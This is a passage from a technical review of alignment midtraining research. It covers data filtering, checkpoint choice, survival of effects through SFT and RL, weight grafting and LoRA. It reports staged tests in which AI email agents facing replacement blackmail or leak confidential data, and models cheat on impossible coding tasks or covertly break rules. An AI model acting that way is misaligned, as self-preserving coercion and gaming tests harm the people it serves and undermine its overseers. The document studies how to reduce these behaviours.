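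Tice and colleagues therefore trained their filtered model from scratch. They removed documents that mentioned AI in certain ways, about 9% of pretraining and 8% of midtraining, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. This lowered the base model's misalignment from 44.7% to 30.9%. After post-training, the difference was only about four points, with 34.9% for the unfiltered model and 30.8% for the filtered one. Adding aligned documents reduced misalignment far more, and combining them with filtering gave no consistent further improvement. For this kind of behaviour, a team may lose little by testing only the interventions it can add late.

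Dangerous knowledge is different, because the aim is for the model never to learn it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The strictest filter rejected any document with at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the topic fell from 43% to 35%. On a harder version, in which the model couldn't compare the answers side by side, it fell from 36% to 24%, which is about chance. Scores on general knowledge hardly changed. Tice and colleagues used the unfiltered checkpoint from this project for their baseline.

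To try to undo the filtering, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 updates, using 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking, which trains LoRA adapters to scramble a model's internal activity on a chosen topic, to the finished unfiltered model. Before any further fine-tuning, circuit breaking performed about as well as filtering and did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions. But fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid its effect, while the filtered models did not regain the removed knowledge.

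Circuit breaking is a safeguard in its own right, but it also shows the problem with using late suppression as a stand-in for data filtering. The suppressed and filtered models would look equivalent on an ordinary test, and only further fine-tuning would reveal that the suppressed model still had the material in some recoverable form, while the filtered model had never learned it.

Adding text is not an easy substitute for removing it either. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers with false information, then mixed the results into the midtraining of a filtered model. They hoped to make the model even more resistant to relearning but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Training on the false documents often raised the model's score on the threat questions. They suspect that the documents made the model familiar enough with biology to pick up on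 clues in the test.

Some parts of a filtering project are still quick to test. A team can run the filter on labelled documents without training a language model. The word list flagged 98% of the target documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged belonged to the target group, depending on the test set. A team can also compare midtraining filters by branching from a filtered pretraining checkpoint. O'Brien and colleagues compared a strict and a more selective midtraining filter on top of the same pretraining filter. The selective one led to slightly lower scores on multiple choice (34.0% against 35.4%) and slightly higher scores on the harder version (26.8% against 24.4%).

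Measuring the full effect of filtering still requires training from scratch, at about 15,600 H100-hours a run, or five days on 128 GPUs. The most expensive filtering pipeline added less than 1% to the computation, but it took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, almost a third as long as the training run. A team without that much compute could train a smaller model from scratch. Its results might not hold for larger models, but the filtered text would be missing from the start of training.

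### Choosing the checkpoint

More pretraining can make a fine-tuned model worse, even though it almost always improves the base model. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an early Allen Institute model. After instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. Overall, it did no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. They did not see this decline in a 7-billion-weight model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

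These checkpoints all came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, prediction error rose more in models that had trained longer. The same happened when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate. Choosing the best learning rate for each model helped in some cases but not others.

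A simplified linear model suggests why this happens. It learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Let σ_n be the strength of the nth feature, γ the size of the noise and d the width of the weight matrices. Learning the nth feature then changes the noisy model's error by at least

(2dγ² − σ_n) × σ_n

The expression is negative for strong features, so learning them can still help. Once σ_n falls below 2dγ², it becomes positive, and each new feature adds more error through its sensitivity to noise than it removes.

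Later work attributes more of the effect to the learning-rate schedule. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) found that lowering the rate makes the pretrained model sharper, meaning that small changes to its weights raise its error more. SFT then makes it forget more. If only the final rate matters, decay can't be the only cause, because the rate decayed to zero for every small model in the controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues. But longer runs also include more updates at low rates, so the two explanations may be compatible.

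In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models pretrained with little or no decay often matched or beat fully decayed models after SFT, despite scoring worse before it. This is another reason to save a checkpoint before the learning rate falls, since the checkpoint with the best base-model scores isn't necessarily the best starting point for a fine-tuning experiment.

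The exact choice of late checkpoint may not matter much for general chat quality. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) applied the same SFT to different checkpoints and compared the resulting chat models. Those from late checkpoints won nearly half their comparisons with the model from the final checkpoint, so they were about equally good. However, the longer the pretraining, the more the model's behaviour depended on the SFT dataset.

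If a treated model and its control start from the same checkpoint, overtraining affects both, so some of its influence cancels out when they are compared. The comparison is still distorted if a sensitive checkpoint also learns more readily from the new documents, or loses their effect more easily in post-training. The treated model could then show a large effect as a base model that mostly disappears after SFT, whereas a less sensitive checkpoint would have shown a smaller but more lasting effect. These overtraining studies measured prediction error, general ability and chat quality, so whether this happens with alignment interventions is an open question.

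The post-training learning rate also matters. Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning with large and small steps produced qualitatively different models even when both reached the same SFT loss. Retuning the rate for each checkpoint may therefore change the behaviour being measured, but keeping it fixed may damage one checkpoint more than another. A sensible check is to repeat the treated and control runs from a second checkpoint, saved before the learning rate fell, and to try both post-training rates on each checkpoint. Each continued-pretraining run takes 36 H100-hours, so most of the extra compute would go to post-training.

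## Does the effect survive the later training that a quick experiment omits?

An experiment that stops after midtraining leaves out the SFT and RL that would normally follow. Either can change the result.

Later training can overwrite what midtraining taught, because each update moves the weights towards whatever the new examples or rewards favour. It can also leave the knowledge in place and change only the behaviour, so that the model still describes a rule correctly but no longer follows it. Even if the treated model loses nothing, the effect can shrink because the same post-training improves the control and narrows the gap. Later training can also strengthen the effect, since some documents do little until it gives the model a use for them. Researchers who tested only straight after midtraining would then reject an intervention that works.

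### Documents that improved later training

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, which is a developer's written account of how a model should behave. They then fine-tuned the models on conversations that follow the spec. The documents mattered mostly in combination with this later training.

A toy version of the experiment used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open base model from Meta. Each copy was given documents that explained the same taste in cheese, but one set attributed it to a liking for affordable things and the other to a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the copy given the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions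 on political questions. The documents had a weaker influence without the cheese examples.

The safety test was more realistic. An AI agent that handles a company's email discovers that the company may replace it, and it could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential information. With both the documents and the fine-tuning, harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, two open models with 32 billion weights each. Fine-tuning alone, on examples that included written reasoning, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. Adding the documents therefore lowered the rate by a further 43 points in the first model and 7 points in the second. These figures are averages over four training seeds, more than most work in this area uses.

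Li and colleagues also varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. The documents helped at every size, and models trained on them needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same result. But when the fine-tuning examples for Qwen3-32B included written reasoning, the version without the documents eventually caught up, and both versions came close to zero misalignment. Either the documents had become redundant or the test was too easy to show any remaining difference. Li and colleagues accept that the benefit may not survive the much heavier reasoning training that commercial models receive.

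Their later training also taught the behaviour that the documents described, and it didn't include RL. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested a pipeline that included RL in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's equivalent of a model spec) and on stories about AI characters who behave admirably. After a small amount of ordinary chat training, the best mixture lowered the rate of blackmail in staged scenarios from 65% to 19%.

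To see whether gains like this would survive RL, they ran a scaled-down pipeline on a model of the Haiku class, Anthropic's smaller line. They prepared four versions:

- a baseline with only SFT on general chat and agent transcripts
- constitution documents, then the same SFT
- constitution documents, then high-quality SFT on harmless behaviour
- constitution documents, then high-quality SFT on questions about the model's values

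All four versions then went through RL in environments that target harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues report that the improvements from the documents and the better SFT persisted, and that RL added to them. Only the comparison between the baseline and the version with the same SFT isolates the effect of the documents, because the other two versions also changed the SFT.

Kutasov and colleagues chose the RL environments most likely to reduce misalignment, so the experiment tests only whether safety-focused RL makes the documents redundant, not whether a long run of RL on maths and code would erode their effect. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the company's agentic misalignment tests, but it also improved its other training data, environments and rewards over the same period.

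### Choosing data with SFT before using it in RL

Much of Anthropic's search for better data used SFT on a finished model, Claude Sonnet 4, because this was quicker to repeat than RL. The model misbehaved in 22% of staged scenarios that involved blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 30 million tokens of transcripts in which an assistant turns down very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%, and increasing these to about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

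Training on a dataset of just 3 million tokens worked equally well. In its conversations, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, which is quite unlike the test, where the AI system faces the dilemma itself. The resulting model also did better than the 85-million-token one on a broader alignment assessment.

That is 28 times less training text, though some of the work moved to preparing the data. Claude reviewed and rewrote the draft prompts, then rewrote the responses to match the constitution more closely. Without the final rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%.

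This experiment measured the models straight after SFT, so it doesn't test whether the effect survives later training. Kutasov and colleagues say that the same prompts had similar effects when they used them in RL with suitable rewards. Where that holds, a team can compare datasets with quick SFT runs and use only the best one in RL. An experiment described below shows a case where it doesn't hold.

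### An effect confined to familiar tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, is less encouraging. OpenAI started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on maths, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training that might hide or strengthen the documents' effect.

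On the multiple-choice questions that came with the documents, the model trained on aligned documents still scored highest after RL, followed, as expected, by the model trained without the documents and then the one trained on misaligned documents. The gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and all three models scored much higher, which left less room for a difference.

The order did not hold on tests that looked less like the documents. On five of seven chat evaluations, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly. On the other two, the model trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, but the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on agentic tests of covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks.

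OpenAI concludes that the effects tend to disappear with reasoning training. The results could also mean that the documents never had much influence on realistic chat and agentic behaviour, so RL had little to remove. The gap on the multiple-choice questions survived RL, which suggests that the type of test matters at least as much as the amount of later training.

OpenAI's experiment also shows why it is useful to train a second model on opposite documents. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents both matched or beat the untreated model on every chat test. A team that had trained only on the aligned documents would have seen an improvement and credited it to their aligned content. OpenAI suggests instead that training on either kind of document makes alignment problems more prominent to the model. The untreated model also trained on 340 million fewer tokens, which could explain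 part of the difference.

### When later examples point the other way

The experiment with the fictional charter uses Dispatch, a task Baines and colleagues built to test what happens when post-training doesn't determine the model's motive. Under the charter, a crew must pass three qualification tests, such as having enough skill for the trading run. Four tie-breakers then decide between the crews that qualify, and the first favors the crew with the fewest runs that year. Cost appears nowhere in the charter, but a dispatcher who only wants profit would pick the cheapest crew.

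Software generates the cases and sets the prices, so the researchers can make the two motives agree in the 8,192 fine-tuning cases and conflict in the test cases.

The drop from 90% to 13% charter-following, described earlier, occurred in GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights that had been midtrained on 190 million tokens of charter documents. In fine-tuning, 164 conflicting examples among the 8,192 were enough to cause it. The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, with midtraining documents about profit-seeking dispatchers and 164 fine-tuning examples that favoured the charter. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which each treated model and its control acted on the motive in the treated model's documents. The controls had the same fine-tuning, but their midtraining used unrelated text.

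| Motive in the documents | Conflicting examples | Treated model | Control | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 0 | 90 | 37 | 53 |
| Charter | 164 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Profit | 0 | 92 | 55 | 37 |
| Profit | 164 | 46 | 9 | 37 |

The charter documents lost most of their effect, but the profit documents kept theirs. Although profit-seeking fell by half in the models trained on the profit documents, it fell just as far in the control. Without the control, both kinds of midtraining would seem to have largely failed.

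Differences in percentage points can mislead when a rate is close to 0% or 100%, so the odds, p / (1 − p), are worth checking too. The charter documents multiplied the odds of following the charter by 15 without conflicting examples and by 2.8 with them. For the profit documents, the figures are 9.4 and 8.6. The contrast therefore doesn't come from using percentage points. It could still be chance, because each cell has only one training seed and this resistance to conflicting examples didn't appear in any of the smaller models.

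The 164 conflicting examples are only 2% of the total, but they can have a large effect because they contain all the fine-tuning evidence about which motive to follow. The other 8,028 fit both motives equally well. The conflicting examples also have exactly the same form as the test. Raising the midtraining dose to a billion tokens only increased charter-following from 13% to 17%.

That makes Dispatch a severe test, though not necessarily an unrealistic one. Commercial post-training data covers so many situations that some examples will probably conflict with the developer's principles. It is harder to say whether they conflict as directly as these 164 examples did.

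The similarity of these two charter-trained models in conversation is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that models which remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less. The Anthropic models had different documents but the same later training, so a knowledge test could show how well the documents had worked. The two Dispatch models shared the same documents, and their different later training changed their actions without removing their knowledge. A quick knowledge test may therefore help compare sets of documents, but it can't show whether post-training has undone their effect on behaviour.

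### SFT as a stand-in for RL

Baines and colleagues also compared SFT and RL on Dispatch, using a Gemma 4 model from Google with 26 billion weights. Both methods used task data containing only cases where charter and profit agree. With SFT, the charter-trained model followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than its control, according to the paper's main text, but the full results list rates of 40% and 20%, a gap of 20 points. With RL and no written reasoning, the gap was 8 points, and both models chose the cheapest crew most of the time. The control had 50 million tokens of midtraining, compared with 190 million for the charter model.

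The difference may arise because SFT trains on supplied answers, while RL strengthens whatever the model already does to earn a reward. Before any task training, the charter-trained Gemma model picked the profitable crew in 32% of conflict cases and the charter's crew in 26%. Both motives earn the same reward when they lead to the same choice, so RL could have strengthened the one that was already more common. Baines and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

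When the model could reason in writing first, midtraining gave it a moderate lead over the control before RL, and the lead shrank slightly over 256 RL updates. The model often referred to the charter in its reasoning, sometimes quoting phrases that had appeared only in the midtraining documents, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

Anthropic reported similar effects from SFT and RL, but with rewards that favoured the aligned behaviour. In Dispatch, the reward favoured neither motive. SFT may be a reasonable substitute for RL when the RL reward will push the model in the same direction as SFT, and a poor one when the model can earn the reward without the intended motive.

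### Fading without any conflict

An effect can fade even when nothing in the later data contradicts it. In a separate experiment, Baines and colleagues wrote midtraining documents about Python 4, an invented version of Python. They then fine-tuned the models on coding solutions that demonstrated four of Python 4's rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. Four other rules, such as writing AND instead of "and", appeared in the documents but not in the solutions.

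After fine-tuning, the models used the demonstrated rules more and the undemonstrated rules less. The table shows how often they used the undemonstrated rules when a problem called for them. The midtraining dose is the number of tokens about Python 4.

| Model | Midtraining dose | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 22 million | 48% | 25% | 9% |
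| Gemma 4 31B | 56 million | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 40 million | 41% | 28% | 11% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 200 million | 75% | 68% | 50% |

A small post-training stage can show that an effect is fragile, but an effect that survives it may still disappear with more training. The 31-billion-weight model seemed to have lost nothing after 256 post-training examples, but after 1,024 it used the undemonstrated rules less than half as often as it had before post-training. Its use of one of these rules, for multiplying matrices, fell from 98% to 94% after 256 examples and to 9% after 1,024.

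More midtraining did help here. GLM-4.5-Air kept two-thirds of its original rate when midtrained on 200 million tokens of Python 4 documents, but only a quarter with 40 million. These comparisons didn't use separate seeds, so the exact proportions may not be reliable.

For a similar test in Dispatch, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that always followed the charter but never depended on two of its seven clauses. On cases that did depend on those clauses, charter midtraining raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 model. So the effect of midtraining carried over only partly to behaviour that fine-tuning hadn't demonstrated.

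### Why the results differ

Whether the later training supported the midtraining explains more of the disagreement than any other difference between the studies. The favourable results came from studies where it did. Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples of the same principles, and Kutasov and colleagues used RL that targeted harmlessness. OpenAI's later training was about maths, code and reasoning, and the later training in Dispatch was neutral or contrary to the midtraining.

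Baines and colleagues tested part of this explanation by repeating the email-agent experiment of Li and colleagues with some of the fine-tuning responses inverted, so that they went against the spec. The results for Qwen2.5-32B were:

| Inverted examples | Misalignment with documents | Misalignment without documents | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% | −38 |
| 2% | 31% | 65% | −34 |

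The inverted examples raised misalignment a lot, but nearly all the benefit of the documents remained. With 20% inverted examples, misalignment reached 67% even with the documents, the same as in the original instruction-tuned model. Qwen3-32B was less sensitive and returned to its original rate only at 80%. The documents still helped at every proportion tested, so conflicting data doesn't always cancel midtraining as thoroughly as it did in the charter experiment. Here the fine-tuning examples were short conversations and the test was a long agentic task, whereas in Dispatch the fine-tuning examples matched the test.

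The documents also differed. Li and colleagues and Anthropic used text that explains the reasons for good behaviour. OpenAI used a single dataset of accounts of AI systems choosing an action in a particular scenario. The Dispatch documents described a fictional procedure, and removing their worked examples cut the gain in charter-following from 43 points to 15 in a 12-billion-weight model. None of the experiments compares all these kinds of document while holding the later training fixed, so it isn't clear how much the content matters.

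The amount of later training is a weaker explanation. It fits the catch-up that Li and colleagues saw with more fine-tuning, and it might explain OpenAI's results. But 164 examples were enough to reverse the behaviour in Dispatch, while Anthropic's improvements lasted through RL. The effect of model differences is hard to isolate because each team used its own models. They can matter, though, since the 4-billion-weight model learned nothing from the charter documents.

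Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Blackmail scenarios were central to Anthropic's results, and they were among the few tests where OpenAI's aligned documents did better than its misaligned ones. OpenAI would have reached a more optimistic conclusion if it had tested only blackmail, and Anthropic might have found a more mixed picture with OpenAI's full set of chat and agentic tests.

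A team without the resources for realistic post-training can still run a stress test. It would fine-tune the treated model and the control on a modest task dataset, once with the dataset unchanged and once with 2% of its examples replaced by conflicting ones. In Dispatch, this stage took 512 updates, and each Gemma run fitted on a single GPU. The test is also worth repeating with several times as many examples, because the loss appeared late in Python 4.

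### Grafting instead of repeating post-training

Grafting, which adds the weight changes from midtraining to a public instruction-tuned model, avoids running post-training again. The sum is:

W_new = W_instruct + (W_midtrained − W_base)

This is ordinary addition and needs no training updates, and it gives outsiders the benefit of post-training that they could not reproduce themselves.

To see when the sum should work, let P(W) be the change that post-training makes to a model that starts with weights W. The public model is then W_base + P(W_base), so the graft comes to

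W_new = W_midtrained + P(W_base)

A full run would instead post-train the midtrained model itself:

W_full = W_midtrained + P(W_midtrained)

The graft is exact if post-training would change both starting models in the same way. For a single small update with learning rate η, the difference between the full run and the graft is roughly

W_full − W_new ≈ −η × H × (W_midtrained − W_base)

where H is the curvature of the post-training loss, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the weights move. The difference is small if midtraining barely moved the weights, or moved them in directions that hardly affect the gradient in post-training. Real post-training takes many updates, over which small differences can build up.

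The derivation also shows that if post-training would have counteracted the midtrained behaviour, the graft leaves out that part of P(W_midtrained). A graft therefore can't show whether the developer's post-training would have erased an effect, and it could make a fragile effect look persistent. It can still show what happens in training after the graft, which is how Baines and colleagues used it for their RL experiments.

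The researchers compared grafting with two other arrangements on a 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 model (appendix B.7). In ordinary midtraining, the documents came before 100 million tokens of instruction training. In the second arrangement, the documents came after the first 90 million of those tokens. For the graft, the researchers trained the base model on the documents and on the instructions separately, then added the two changes together. All three used the same 16 million tokens of midtraining and the same task examples. The researchers show the results in a chart but don't state how closely the three agree. The instruction stage was also much smaller than a commercial developer's, so even close agreement wouldn't validate a graft onto a public model.

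A later case in the same paper suggests that grafts can give misleading results. Baines and colleagues grafted the Python 4 midtraining onto Google's public 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 model. The grafted model solved none of the Python 4 problems. It also rarely used the language's rules, unlike the models that went through midtraining and instruction training in the usual order. After fine-tuning on 512 examples and then RL, its use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%, while its use of the undemonstrated rules levelled off at around 20%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the graft was onto a reasoning model and the usual pipeline produced ordinary chat models. Still, a team that tested only the graft might have wrongly concluded that the midtraining taught the model almost nothing.

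Better measurements exist for ordinary skills. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, took the weight change from fine-tuning one version of a model and added it to another version. This is the same sum as a graft, with the midtrained model as the new version. When they added the instruction tuning of Llama 3.0 8B to the Llama 3.1 base model, its score on an instruction-following test rose from 36% to 83%, slightly above the official Llama 3.1 instruction-tuned model. On a set of hard maths problems, though, it reached only 30%, compared with 50% for the official model, because the older update also transferred the older version's weaker maths.

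They then ran a controlled test on five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same maths examples and added the resulting weight change to the others. The table gives the finished base model's accuracy on school-level maths problems after each addition.

| Weight change added to the finished base model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| From a checkpoint about a third of the way through pretraining | 19.6% |
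| From the end of pretraining | 70.3% |
| From halfway through midtraining | 77.1% |
| Its own fine-tuning | 75.5% |

When grafted onto the later model, the weight change from fine-tuning a checkpoint halfway through midtraining worked as well as fine-tuning that model directly. A change from the end of pretraining gave about half the benefit, and one from early pretraining wrecked the model. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models that are linearly connected, meaning that the error stays low all along the straight line between their weights. A team can check this before grafting by averaging the two base models in different proportions and measuring the loss of each mixture, which requires no training.

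Alignment midtraining is usually short enough to count as a close case. The 190 million tokens of charter documents, with an equal amount of replay data, come to about 1,450 updates, compared with 12,000 for OLMo 2's midtraining. But Lin and colleagues measured skills that fine-tuning was meant to add, and didn't test whether a midtrained motive survives when the weight changes are added together. The Python 4 graft also failed despite an even shorter midtraining stage.

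They also found that a model made this way can learn faster in further fine-tuning, and reach higher final accuracy, than the plain base model. A team could graft first and then run a short stage of real post-training on the result. That would take longer than the addition alone, but the later training could then act on the midtrained behaviour.

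## Does a low-rank adapter reproduce full fine-tuning?

With a modest dataset and the right learning rate, a model trained with a low-rank adapter usually learns a task as well as it would with full fine-tuning. Adapters are a less reliable guide to the side effects of full fine-tuning, such as refusing harmless requests or becoming misaligned on subjects that the training data never mentioned. Many alignment experiments are designed to measure these side effects.

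### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) replaces such a matrix, W, with

W' = W + (α/r) × BA

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The researcher chooses the rank r, usually between 1 and a few hundred, and a fixed scaling factor α. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

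For an m × n weight matrix, full fine-tuning trains m × n parameters, and LoRA at rank r trains r × (m + n). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, LoRA trains 131,072 parameters instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many.

An adapter's rank limits what it can do, while full fine-tuning has no such limit. A rank-1 adapter measures one feature of a layer's input and adds one fixed pattern to the output, in proportion to that feature. A rank-16 adapter has 16 such pairs of feature and pattern.

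### What an adapter saves

Training 0.8% of the numbers doesn't make an update 100 times faster. For an N by N matrix, full fine-tuning needs three calculations per token, each with about N² multiplications. The forward pass computes the layer's output, the backward pass carries the error back to earlier layers, and a further calculation works out how W itself should change. LoRA skips only this last one, because the model still has to run forwards and backwards through the frozen weights. Training A and B adds about 6Nr multiplications, so the cost relative to full fine-tuning is

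(2N² + 6Nr) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2r/N

This derivation comes from *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter needs 67% of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, and a rank-256 adapter needs 79%. On the same hardware, an adapter can therefore make training at most 1.5 times as fast if arithmetic is the bottleneck. The speedup is smaller in RL because generating answers needs only the forward pass, where LoRA saves no arithmetic.

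Memory use falls much further with an adapter. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 16 GB. In a common set-up, full fine-tuning also stores a gradient, a higher-precision copy and Adam's two running averages for every weight, which brings the total to about 128 GB, more than the 80 GB on an H100. A rank-16 adapter for the same model has about 44 million weights, and training it adds less than 1 GB to the original 16 GB. Both methods also need some working memory.

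In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared full fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter (LoRA) on a 32-billion-parameter model. Full fine-tuning took eight H100s, while LoRA ran on a single GB10, a chip used in a desktop machine. The LoRA run may well have taken longer, because a GB10 is much slower than an H100.

Training an adapter on fewer GPUs saves the most calendar time when GPUs are scarce. If full fine-tuning takes an hour on eight GPUs, a rank-16 adapter would take about 40 minutes on the same eight, or 5.4 hours on one, assuming the work divides perfectly. If one GPU is free now but eight won't be free for 12 hours, the adapter result arrives after 5.4 hours and the full fine-tuning result after 13. If all eight are already free and the team has only one experiment to run, the adapter saves only about 20 minutes.

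Adapters also make it easier to store the models from a large set of runs. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used adapters to create 12 misaligned models, each trained on bad examples from a different combination of topic and task. They then tried to repair each model with good examples from each of the 12 combinations separately, which took 144 further runs per base model. Saving all 156 results as full copies of an 8-billion-weight model would take 2.5 terabytes, while saving them as rank-32 adapters would take about 27 gigabytes.

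One server can also hold the base model and many adapters, and generate answers from all of them in the same batch. A team that tests ten datasets can load the base model once and evaluate all ten treated models and the control together. When evaluation takes almost half the total time, as in the 13-hour version of the invented example, this may save more time than the faster updates do.

### When an adapter learns as well

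Schulman and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on an instruction-following dataset and a reasoning dataset. They varied the adapter rank from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for each set-up, including full fine-tuning. Earlier comparisons had often used the same learning rate for adapters and full fine-tuning.

High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had almost the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters learned as quickly at first but then fell behind, and the lowest ranks fell behind soonest. Thinking Machines attributes this to the limited amount of information an adapter can store. An adapter that reaches this limit still improves, but it learns more slowly from further examples.

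Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* gives a very rough rule for avoiding this: the adapter should have at least as many weights as the dataset has tokens the model must learn to produce. For an 8-billion-weight model, a rank-32 adapter has about 87 million weights, which is ample for a few thousand example answers but not for large document datasets.

The adapter also has to cover the right layers. Each block of a language model has attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. Adapting both is the safe choice. Early LoRA work often adapted only the attention matrices, but Schulman and colleagues found that models learned less well this way than when only the feed-forward matrices were adapted, even though both adapters had about 0.25 billion trainable parameters.

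The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, which is the most important result for anyone switching methods. A fit across 14 models gave a factor of 9.8. The researchers have no adequate theory to explain this factor. For runs shorter than about 100 updates, they suggest a factor of around 15, based on what they call anecdotal evidence. The adapter's B matrix starts at zero, so the adapter barely affects the output in the first few updates, and a short run spends a larger share of its time in that phase.

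People often keep their old learning rate when they move to LoRA and conclude that LoRA works poorly, according to the *LoRA Primer*. In an alignment experiment, the same mistake would produce a false negative.

The scaling factor matters as much as the learning rate. BA is a sum of r rank-one pieces, and the expected first update to each piece doesn't depend on r. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the expected first step is the same at every rank. Rank-stabilised LoRA divides by √r instead, so the first step grows with √r. Two experiments with the same learning rate can therefore train at very different speeds if their scaling factors differ.

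Even with the standard formula, the best learning rate still depends somewhat on rank. Schulman and colleagues found that it was lower at rank 1, and *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* reports that it shifts whenever the adapter's size changes.

LoRA also compared less well with full fine-tuning at large batch sizes. On a 10,000-example dataset, the gap was small at a batch size of 32 but widened as the batch grew, and raising the rank didn't help. Adapter experiments may therefore be harder to speed up by spreading larger batches across more GPUs.

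Thinking Machines offers LoRA fine-tuning as a service, so outside checks are useful. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 6,400 instruction examples and searched for the best learning rate in each case.

| Method | Best learning rate | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.000025 | 1.8457 |
| LoRA, rank 256, all layers | 0.00025 | 1.8457 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all layers | 0.00022 | 1.8473 |
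| LoRA, rank 1, all layers | 0.00012 | 1.8489 |
| LoRA, rank 256, feed-forward only | 0.0003 | 1.8491 |
| LoRA, rank 256, attention only | 0.00035 | 1.8548 |

The tenfold difference in learning rate and the weakness of attention-only adapters both appear again. All the losses are close and the training curves were noisy, so their exact order may not mean much. Each run lasted only 200 updates, too few to test the capacity limit. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, found a limit when it trained models to write clinical notes. At 30,000 examples, adapters of rank 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning, while those of rank 8 and above kept up.

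Tastan et al., in *LoFT*, still report a gap between standard LoRA and full fine-tuning, which they narrow by keeping the optimiser's running averages closer to those of full fine-tuning.

These comparisons mostly use the loss on new examples of the training task. An alignment team usually wants to know what else changed.

### Why RL needs so little capacity

Schulman and colleagues used RL to train models on maths problems, rewarding correct answers. A rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of RL. In longer runs on harder problems, adapters and full fine-tuning also produced similar reasoning, with more backtracking and self-checking as training went on.

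They had expected this from an argument about information. In supervised learning, every token of an example answer tells the model something. In the simplest form of RL, a whole answer earns a single reward. The update is

G = S × Adv

where S is the direction that would make this answer more likely, and Adv, the advantage, is how much better its reward was than usual. The model and its answer determine S without any reference to the reward. Everything that the update can reveal about what the developer rewards must therefore come through Adv, a single number. If Adv can take one of K values, it carries at most log₂K bits. For an answer marked right or wrong, that is about one bit.

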